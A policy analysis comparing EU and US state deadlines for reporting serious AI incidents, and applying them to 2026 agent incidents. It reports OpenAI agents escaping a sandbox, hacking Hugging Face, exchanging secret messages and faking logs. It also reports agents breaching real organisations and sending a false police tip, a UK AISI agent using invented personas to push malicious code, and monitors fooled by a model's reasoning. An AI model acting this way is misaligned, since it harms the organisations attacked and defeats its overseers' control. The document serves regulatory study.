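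Once the duty has practical effect, a provider will report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where that was, it should report to the authority where the deployer has its place of business, under the European Commission's draft guidance. When one company makes both the model and the product built on it, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*. OpenAI would therefore probably report an incident with a recruitment tool built on its own model to the AI Office, whereas a start-up that built a similar tool on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority.

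The two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement" concerns breaches of EU law that harm collective interests, such as public health, in several member states. The Commission interprets the rule as requiring a report only if the breach is also a serious incident. Two days may be too short to establish whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible, so the Commission's draft asks providers to send an initial report while they are still unsure. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report whenever the provider needs one to meet the deadline.

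The Commission's draft template for these reports has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. After filing, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft, software updates and changes to log files may count as such alterations, so a provider that wants to patch a dangerous system overnight may have to contact the authority first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

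### Staged reports on general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so they may not yet have to report incidents involving those models.

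Article 55 requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents, but it sets no deadline in days. The deadlines in the table come from the Code of Practice, which METR says Meta has not signed. A non-signatory must show that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission could only accuse it of "undue delay", which is harder to prove than a missed date. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, and a signatory that missed a Code deadline would struggle to argue that the delay was reasonable.

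The Code separates the first report from the full explanation. Signatories must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause, any patterns found through monitoring, and the corrective measures the signatory has taken or recommends. Signatories must also tell the companies and people who use their models how to report incidents, and must keep records for at least five years.

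The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. That may reassure a company's lawyers about filing a report, but not necessarily about its contents.

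### Short reports to the states

California requires much less information. Gluck lists four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. New York has the same requirements. An engineer could write such a report in an afternoon, which leaves most of California's 15 days for deciding whether the event qualifies. Neither state sets a schedule of follow-up reports, as the Code does, so an account written in the first few days may be the only one the state receives.

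Under the separate 24-hour duty in New York and Illinois, a developer that sees an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency. SB 53 likewise refers to "an authority" rather than only to Cal OES. This makes sense in an emergency, but it means the office compiling a state's incident figures might not be the first to hear of the most urgent cases.

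California and New York must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. These reports could be hard to verify, as Gluck notes, but they give each state at least one source of information that does not depend on the developer's judgement.

The laws cover slightly different sets of companies. The EU's duty generally begins at 10^25 computing operations and the states' at 10^26, so a developer whose largest model falls between the two would report to the EU but not to California. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at universities.

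The penalties differ more than the deadlines. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million, compared with $1 million for one unreported incident in California. Frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must also report incidents in California but do not face this fine.

### What starts the clock

Fifteen days from a death and fifteen days from the end of an investigation can be months apart. Each law chooses a different starting point:

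- Article 73 sets its outer limit from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. A probable causal link, or mere suspicion after a death, makes the report due immediately.
- The Code of Practice counts from the day a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.
- SB 53 counts from the developer's discovery of the critical safety incident.
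- The RAISE Act counts from the moment the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from the moment it learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that one has.

If the reporting deadline is counted from the day a company confirms the cause, the company has an incentive to investigate slowly, since that postpones the deadline. Counting from the day of the harm avoids this problem. But a developer may hear of a death long before anyone connects it with AI, and could then miss a deadline it had no reason to think applied.

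New York's "reasonable belief" standard is a sensible compromise because it depends on the facts the developer has, not only on the conclusion it chooses to draw. If an engineer finds logs showing that an agent disabled a safety alarm shortly before a fatal accident, the developer cannot delay the reporting deadline by postponing the meeting where managers would decide what the logs mean. There may still be a dispute about whether the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's.

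Article 73's reference to the deployer creates a similar uncertainty. A hospital might notice a fault days before the software company does, and the words "where applicable" leave unclear when the hospital's knowledge starts the company's reporting period. The Act will require deployers that identify a serious incident to tell the provider immediately, but the Omnibus delayed that duty.

None of these clocks helps if nobody notices the event, as happened for weeks in some of the 2026 cases.

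### A worked example

Suppose a developer builds an AI agent on its own frontier model and sells it to an ambulance service. The agent is allowed to recommend which ambulance to send but has instructions not to send one itself. One night it diverts an ambulance anyway, and the patient waiting for that ambulance dies. The developer learns of the death on day 0, suspects a link with the agent on day 3 and confirms the link on day 12.

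The Act lists dispatching ambulances as a high-risk use. Suppose also that the developer has signed the Code and that all five duties apply, which could not happen before December 2027. The table shows when the report would be due, counting from each possible starting point.

| Duty | Counting from the death (day 0) | Counting from suspicion (day 3) | Counting from confirmation (day 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
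| Article 73 | Day 10 at the latest | Day 3, immediately | Already overdue |
| Code of Practice (10 days) | Day 10 | Day 13 | Day 22 |
| SB 53 (15 days) | Day 15 | Day 18 | Day 27 |
| RAISE Act (72 hours) | Clock does not start | Day 6 | Day 15 |
| Illinois SB 315 (72 hours) | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 15 |

Article 73 sets the clearest deadline. Because a patient has died, the developer must report as soon as it suspects a link, so the report is due on day 3. The ten-day limit matters only if the developer can argue that its suspicion on day 3 was too vague to count, and the limit can be calculated in two ways. If learning of the death on day 0 made the developer aware of a serious incident, the limit falls on day 10. The developer would then have to send an incomplete report, because it does not confirm the link until day 12. But a serious incident is by definition one in which an AI system led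 to the harm, and on day 0 the developer knew only that a patient had died. On that reading, the ten days begin on day 3 at the earliest, which puts the limit on day 13 at the earliest. If the ambulance service had noticed the agent's mistake two days before the developer heard of the death, and its knowledge counted, the limit would fall on day 8.

Under the Code, the report is due on day 13 if suspecting the agent counts as being aware of the model's involvement, and on day 22 if only confirmation counts. Day 13 is the safer deadline, since a developer that reported on day 22 would have to explain why waiting 19 days was not undue delay. If it filed on day 13 and the case was still open, an update would be due by day 41. If it resolved the case on day 60, the final report would be due by day 120.

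California's reporting deadlines apply only if this event is a critical safety incident. An agent that ignores its instructions looks like a loss of control, but the law also requires the loss of control to have caused the death. In this example the agent only contributed to the death, and a slow road or an earlier shortage of ambulances may have contributed too. If the event qualifies, the report is due by day 18 if the developer "discovered" the incident when it suspected the link, or by day 27 if it did so when it confirmed the link. Day 15 is the least likely deadline, because on day 0 the developer had discovered a death but not a critical safety incident. If the agent is still dispatching ambulances on day 3 and could do the same again, the danger may be imminent, in which case the developer has until day 4 to alert an authority.

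New York's definition is the same as California's, so it raises the same doubt about causation. If the event qualifies and the facts behind the suspicion on day 3 support a reasonable belief, the report is due on day 6. If the developer had only a hunch on day 3, the report is due three days after the evidence became strong enough to support that belief, and by day 15 at the latest. The dates would be the same in Illinois if its reporting period starts in the same way.

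Counting from confirmation instead of suspicion delays California's deadline by nine days, more than the five-day gap between the EU's limit for a death and California's ordinary limit. New York's three-day deadline, if counted from confirmation, ends on day 15, the same day as California's fifteen-day deadline counted from the death. Lawmakers who want faster reports could therefore gain more by defining "discovery" than by shortening the deadline.

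### Cybersecurity and data-protection reports

The ambulance case could also require reports under older EU laws. If the agent had exposed patients' records, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would give the organisation responsible for the data 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the data-protection authority. If the agent had also severely disrupted the service, NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, could require an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Those two duties would normally fall on the ambulance service, while the AI Act's duty falls on the developer. The same events could therefore lead to three reports from two organisations to three authorities, each describing them differently.

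One of these reports can also lead to another. An AI provider may learn that a customer has reported a severe disruption under NIS2 and that the provider's system caused it. If the disruption is irreversible, the provider should also treat it as a serious incident under the AI Act, according to the Commission's draft guidance. The provider depends on the customer to tell it about the disruption, and has only two days to report after becoming aware.

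Article 73 requires certain providers that already report under other EU laws to report only incidents involving fundamental rights, which avoids some duplicate reports. In finance, for example, companies already report major technology failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that they would have to file an additional AI Act report only for incidents such as discriminatory loan approvals.

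This works less well for personal data. Data protection is itself a fundamental right in the EU, so the one category that Article 73 keeps is also the most likely to overlap with the GDPR. If a bank's credit-scoring system exposed the files of a million applicants, the bank might have to notify the data-protection authority, and the system's provider might have to report the same leak under the AI Act. A leak affecting one applicant would probably not need the AI Act report, because the draft guidance counts only large-scale interference with rights.

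The Commission has proposed a single entry point for incident reports, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company could file one notification there, and it would reach the authorities responsible for several laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR. The proposal is part of a wider package that originally included the AI Omnibus, which legislators separated so that they could pass it before August 2026. The package's amendments to the GDPR and NIS2 were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

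The proposed single entry point does not appear to cover serious-incident reports under the AI Act. If legislators adopt it, the ambulance service could send its two reports through one website, but the developer would still have to report separately.

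## How the rules applied to the AI agent incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' computer systems. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), none of these breakouts had clearly met the threshold of SB 53 or the matching laws in New York and Illinois by 30 November. OpenAI filed a formal report with the EU's AI Office after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required it to.

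### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such work and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. Arnold and Llerena recount that the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then hacked Hugging Face, apparently without any human telling them to. KQED points out that the models had instructions to hack, but no instructions to leave the test or break into another company's servers.

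OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, and said so publicly the next day. SB 53 and the AI Act put the duty to report on developers, so neither law could have produced a report in the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's conclusion.

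OpenAI briefed the European Commission before going public, so the briefing must have come within roughly a day of OpenAI identifying its agents. On 31 July a Commission official said the Commission would check whether more formal follow-up was necessary, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. Euractiv reports that OpenAI also formally notified the AI Office. The date of that notification does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether it met the Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. If the five days began on 20 July, they ended on 25 July.

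### What the August investigations added

No AI law required OpenAI to explain the breach to the public. In August it published a technical report anyway, and it gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, access to some of its records.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Mission Local's summary of the findings, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's scoring program worked, whereas early accounts had described them stealing the test's answers.

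OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

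In July, Arnold and Llerena had listed what outsiders would need to know to judge the breach: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressures the task put on the models, how OpenAI detected the breach, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and how quickly it warned the people affected. METR and Redwood could study the agents' behaviour, but under the terms they could not investigate most of the questions about the company.

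Even so, the public learned far more from them than it would have under SB 53. Had the law applied, OpenAI would have had to send California little more than a short statement. A final report under the EU's Code must also include the root cause and corrective measures, which are close to the subjects METR and Redwood agreed not to cover. But OpenAI would write that report itself, and the Commission would not have to publish it.

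### Why California did not require a report

Three of SB 53's four categories require actual harm, and the breach fits none of them. It injured nobody, so it could not count as a weight theft or a loss of control, even though OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the everyday sense. The financial harm was far too limited for the third category, which requires a catastrophic risk to have come true.

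The remaining category, deception of the developer, applies only when the deception gets around controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents may have tried to pass off stolen information as their own work, or they may have just used every means available to solve the task. Nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's finding that agents faked parts of their logs makes deception much easier to argue.

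One condition in SB 53 is that the deception happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than the one Mission Local describes, which applies to any incident during an evaluation. The breach happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition too.

They consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking skills make an agent more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a breach that does limited damage is far from a mass-casualty event. The August findings weaken this objection a little, since hundreds of agents attacking together and falsifying records could do more damage elsewhere. The findings hardly settle the question, because the law doesn't define how much extra risk is "material".

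California's officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR published the evidence of faked logs 16 days after he spoke. A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the outcome to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In the remarks Mission Local quotes, neither official said which condition the breach failed to meet. A developer that finds faked logs next year will therefore learn little from this case about whether it must report them.

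Other officials were less satisfied. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, believes that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Since the hack, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the hack, even though it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

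### Whether EU law required a report

Herbosch and his co-author, Hannes Bastians, conclude that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach but may not require reports of later incidents. Fischer and Presta cite that article for nearly the opposite view, that the Act's definition arguably does not cover the breach. They point out that the breach caused none of the harms the Act lists.

Article 3(49), read on its own, supports Fischer and Presta. Of the four harms it lists, harm to property comes closest to fitting. Hugging Face bore costs, but it stopped the intrusion within days, so it is hard to call the harm serious.

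The argument for a duty to report is stronger under the Commission's interpretation. Its guidelines on general-purpose models treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, as Fischer and Presta acknowledge, and so does the Code of Practice. The guidelines are not binding, and a court might prefer the narrower text. But the Commission imposes the fines, so a developer that relied on the narrow reading would take a considerable risk.

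The Act also exempts research and testing before release. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts OpenAI's test out of the Act's reach, according to Constantin, and MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts are discussing whether to amend the Act to cover models still in testing. A possible reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which include a working company's servers. The Commission official who said that the Act can apply once an escaped model affects the EU market made a similar argument.

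Some details of the July breach made it easier to apply the Act to it. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models as unreleased, so OpenAI could not easily claim that the whole event was research on a model not yet on the market. Hugging Face is also widely used, so an attack on it plausibly affects businesses in the EU.

A later incident could lack both features. If an unreleased model escaped by itself and broke into a small firm in Brazil, its developer could argue that the model was exempt and that nothing had happened on the EU market. If the model instead attacked a German firm and failed, the developer could argue that the attempt had caused no harm. Both escapes would reveal the same weakness in the developer's containment as the July breach did, but whether the AI Office heard about them could depend on where the model went and whether its attack succeeded.

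Because OpenAI chose to report, the Commission did not have to settle any of this in July. It could not have fined OpenAI then anyway, since its power to do so began on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack.

### The German wiki and RubyGems

Outsiders discovered two more incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site. Researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color. The story became public on 4 September.

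Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. Asked about the wiki on 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it, but he declined to say when it had arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack but not the wiki incident. Regnier did not specify in his quoted remarks which event the report described, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report. Alternatively, OpenAI may have reported the wiki incident late and Euractiv may have relied on older information.

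If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, it may not have needed to. Hennis (2026) places the incident below the Act's threshold in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, and followed this a day later with *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The definition seems to support this view. A developers' wiki is not critical infrastructure, the edits injured nobody, and a wiki's owner can usually restore earlier versions of its pages. The agents also tried to exploit the site's flaws, which brings the incident closer to the cybersecurity breaches in the Code, although an attempt may not count as a breach.

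Voluntary reports of events below the reporting threshold give the AI Office useful information, but they make its incident counts harder to compare between developers. Suppose a cautious developer reports ten events, eight of them below the threshold, while a less cautious one reports only the two it clearly must. The cautious developer will appear to have had five times as many serious incidents, although both had two.

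The incident at RubyGems, an online software registry, became public on 11 September. Independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw.

OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems, and Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. On the public facts, though, the AI Act may not have required a report under either account. The agents did nothing reportable according to OpenAI, while the researchers say they tried to exploit a flaw, which caused no known harm, and the Act does not cover events that merely could have led to harm. Under the US guidance of October 2026, the events the researchers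 describe could count as a control incident, or at least a control near-miss.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed more cases of its models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

### Anthropic's breaches and test submissions

Anthropic found its three breaches by searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, described them at the California hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet, and the models entered the systems of real organisations, apparently still treating everything they encountered as part of the exercise. Guru said that the models used very basic techniques and affected no customer data, and that the safeguards on Anthropic's released models would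 have blocked the attacks. Anthropic stopped the tests, told the three organisations and asked an outside group to review the case. It published its findings on 30 July.

SB 53 did not cover these breaches either, according to Mission Local. They fit the deception category even less well than the Hugging Face attack did, because a model that mistakes a real company for a practice target is not deceiving its developer.

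The breaches are also hard to classify under the federal definition of a control incident, which requires "uninstructed" action. The problem resembles that of a trainee locksmith who is told to open every door in a practice building, walks through a connecting door that someone left unlocked, and starts on the office next door. He is following his instructions, but his teacher never meant them to apply there. Because the federal guidance recognises implicit limits, the breaches could still count as control incidents.

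Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, seems to see such events differently. He told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). That matters for liability because a company has less of an excuse if its system followed instructions. But if NIST applied the same reasoning to its definition of a control incident, few of the year's breaches would qualify.

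The other two Anthropic cases are the visa applications on the State Department's website and the false homicide tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic disclosed the tip in October.

Neither case fits SB 53. The false tip may have misled the police, but the law's deception category covers only deception of the developer. Neither case clearly falls under the AI Act's four harms either. A false homicide report could become a serious incident if responding officers injured someone, but there is no sign that this happened. The federal definition fits better because it does not require harm, and an operator would hardly expect a test to reach the police.

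### The Medicare portal and Google's Gemini

An OpenAI agent also breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

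This violated none of the five reporting duties compared earlier, because those duties require reports to the developer's regulators, not to the organisation that an agent has attacked. A developer could report a breach to EU and California regulators on time without telling the victim. The order of notification matters a great deal to the victim, who may need to close a security hole that same day.

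OpenAI's excuse is common in reporting systems. A company that wants to be accurate waits until it has all the facts, and in the meantime nobody else can act on what it already knows. The EU's rules try to prevent this delay by accepting an incomplete first report.

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Many reporting periods start when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer can still report on time under SB 53 even if an outside tester notices a breach and waits three weeks to tell it. The laws would work better for outside testing if contracts required testers to tell the developer about incidents immediately.

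### How long the incidents took to surface

The table lists the known dates but omits the visa applications, whose dates are unclear. Anadolu Agency dates the earliest of Anthropic's test runs to April.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | When a government heard | When it became public | Days from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July, 7 days after the attack ended | Commission, before OpenAI's statement | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 3 and 8 from the end of the attack |
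| OpenAI, German wiki | 11 May–2 July | Unclear | Commission by 7 September, but accounts conflict | 4 September | 116 from the start, 64 from the end |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May | Unclear | No formal report to the Commission by 18 September | 11 September | 103 to 133 |
| Anthropic, three breaches | From April | Late July, at least 82 days after the earliest | Commission, before publication | 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
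| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | July | 72 days later | Unclear | October | At least 72 |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | Australia, about 30 days after OpenAI noticed | By 23 September | Unclear |
| Google, three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | After a newspaper's inquiry | Nearly 60 |

The reporting deadline in New York and Illinois will be 12 days shorter than California's, a small gain compared with the 72 days Anthropic took to notice the false tip to the police. The Hugging Face attack became public fastest, but its victim was a technology company that could detect an intruder itself, and a small charity might not have noticed for months.

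The list of known incidents depends heavily on who could notice them. Anyone could read the wiki's pages, RubyGems is a public registry, and Hugging Face had reason to announce that it had been attacked. If an agent broke a rule inside its developer's own network, the public would hear about it only if the developer found it and chose to disclose it.

These cases therefore cannot show how many similar events went unreported. They also cannot show which developer has the safest agents, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't. Anthropic has published the size of its search, and its results amount to one breach per 47,000 test logs. Applying that rate to other developers would mean assuming that they run similar tests with similar safeguards and that Anthropic's search missed nothing.

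The Commission has the same difficulty. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said in November that it had received incident reports but lacked a complete picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

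### The inquiries that followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to many providers, asking about security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), testing by outside experts, and the monitoring of models in use. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the cases the Act's first enforcement test. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, which The Next Web had not verified independently.

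These requests let the AI Office investigate without first settling the dispute about the research exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic both have advanced models on the market, and the Act requires them to keep those models secure and assess their risks. The AI Office can therefore ask how they contain their agents, whether or not a particular escape counts as a serious incident. The exemption would matter more if the Commission tried to fine a company for what an unreleased model did during a test.

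On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, this time about the incidents themselves. It asked how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Complete incident reports would already have given the office most of this information.

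Virkkunen also told reporters that the companies must always report "any incident" to the Commission. The Act requires them to report only serious incidents. She may have been speaking loosely, but the difference matters to a company deciding whether to report a case like RubyGems. If the Commission does expect reports of lesser incidents, it has not yet made this a binding rule.

It is unclear whether the EU inquiry has become a formal investigation. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office opened one. But when reporters asked Virkkunen in November what might come next, she said that the Commission always starts with requests for information and can also open investigations, which suggests that it had not yet opened one. By the start of December, the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or a decision on whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

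In the United States, the FTC used its consumer-protection powers instead of a reporting law. It disclosed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September, and on 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation also covers METR, according to Infobae, although METR had no part in causing the incidents and had helped explain them. Independent researchers may be more reluctant to accept such work if it can draw them into an investigation. By early November the FTC had taken no formal action against OpenAI or Anthropic.

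## How safety institutes define and monitor risk

Safety institutes study what AI models could do and how likely they are to do it, ideally before anyone is harmed. Most of their evidence comes from tests. In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, UK AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. These actions reveal a good deal about how agents misbehave, but the reporting duties in the EU and the US states probably covered none of them.

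### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

Institutes measure dangerous capabilities, the tendency to take actions that nobody authorised, and the strength of the safeguards that should prevent harm.

A capability test measures the most a model can do. For example, UK AISI tests hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. UK AISI switches off the developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, so that they don't limit what the model can do in the test.

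A model that is good at hacking may never do it uninvited, so its tendency to hack needs a separate test. After its own breaches, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Its Mythos 5 model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, since the exercise was a simulation and the models described it as one before they acted.

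METR (2026) describes a test of safeguards in which a researcher played a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find such sabotage very hard. Anthropic's later results are less reassuring. It tried monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they missed the Mythos 5 breach because the model kept writing that its target was simulated.

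Tests of all these kinds can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from over 100 experts, warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Good scores also don't reliably predict behaviour in ordinary use. In one study the report cites, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Institutes therefore also need evidence from real use.

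### Why a test result is rarely an incident

Tests on AI models can reveal something about the danger of future harm, but their results are generally not reported as incidents. Crash tests are similar, in that engineers learn about the danger to future drivers without anyone filing an accident report.

Suppose an institute gives an agent a hacking task 100 times with its filters off, and in 20 runs the agent attacks a company outside the exercise. The attack rate under those conditions is 20%. To turn that rate into a risk, someone must estimate how often people will give agents such tasks, how often the filters will fail and how much damage an attack would do. If users set 1,000 such tasks a year and the filters stop 99% of attacks, the expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.01, or two a year. If the filters stop only 90%, it is 20 a year. Only the 20% attack rate comes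 from the test, and the other numbers may be little better than guesses.

A result like this usually falls outside the reporting laws. If the company under attack is simulated, nobody has been harmed, and both the EU AI Act and SB 53 make exceptions for testing. The reporting duties also fall on developers, so an institute that discovers a danger is not required to report it. On the OECD's scale, the result would at most reveal an AI hazard.

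### UK AISI's 122 runs

The July test became a real event because UK AISI had given the agents live internet access to download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one and had run seven models across the two, for a total of 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then searched all 122 runs using automated scans and expert review, and found the 19 actions in 10 of them.

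Most of the actions were part of one attempt by an agent running on Mythos 5 to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to vouch for the code and sent messages to the project's maintainers. After somebody publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent decided to wait a few minutes before posting a favourable review from a second account, so that the review would look independent, according to a technical report diagram reproduced in Willison (2026). A human maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

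UK AISI says it is treating the event as "a serious incident", but only in the everyday sense. The attempts failed, so they would not meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. SB 53's deception category doesn't fit either, because the agent deceived a software maintainer, not the agent's own developer. The US definition of a control incident fits best. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, but limits can be implicit under the US guidance, and few people would think a hacking exercise includes inventing false identities to trick a stranger.

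Willison, a software developer, wasn't surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. UK AISI accepts that its set-up contributed. It had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the permitted scope. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, and the internet access that let an agent reach the maintainer doesn't explain why the agent lied.

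### Why 8.2% and 0.004% are not comparable

UK AISI's ten problem runs out of 122 are a rate of 8.2%. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six problem runs out of 141,006, or 0.004%. The two rates measure different things, so they don't show that agents misbehave about 1,900 times as often at UK AISI as at Anthropic.

| | UK AISI, July 2026 | Anthropic, first review |
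|---|---|---|
| Problem runs | 10 of 122 | 6 of 141,006 |
| Rate | 8.2%, or about 1 in 12 | 0.004%, or about 1 in 23,500 |
| Internet access | Deliberately open | Open by mistake in the problem runs, where the instructions said there was none |
| What counted as a problem | Action beyond the scope of the test, even if it failed | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems |
| Runs searched | One evaluation, after it set off an alarm | Cyber evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet |
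| Models | Seven, from at least two developers | Claude models only |

The different definitions alone could account for much of the gap. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while UK AISI also counted failed attempts. Under Anthropic's definition, perhaps only one of UK AISI's ten problem runs would count, or none. The clearest candidate is a run in which the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment where a suspicious outsider had opened the malicious code. Counting only that run would give a rate of 0.8% (1 of 122 runs).

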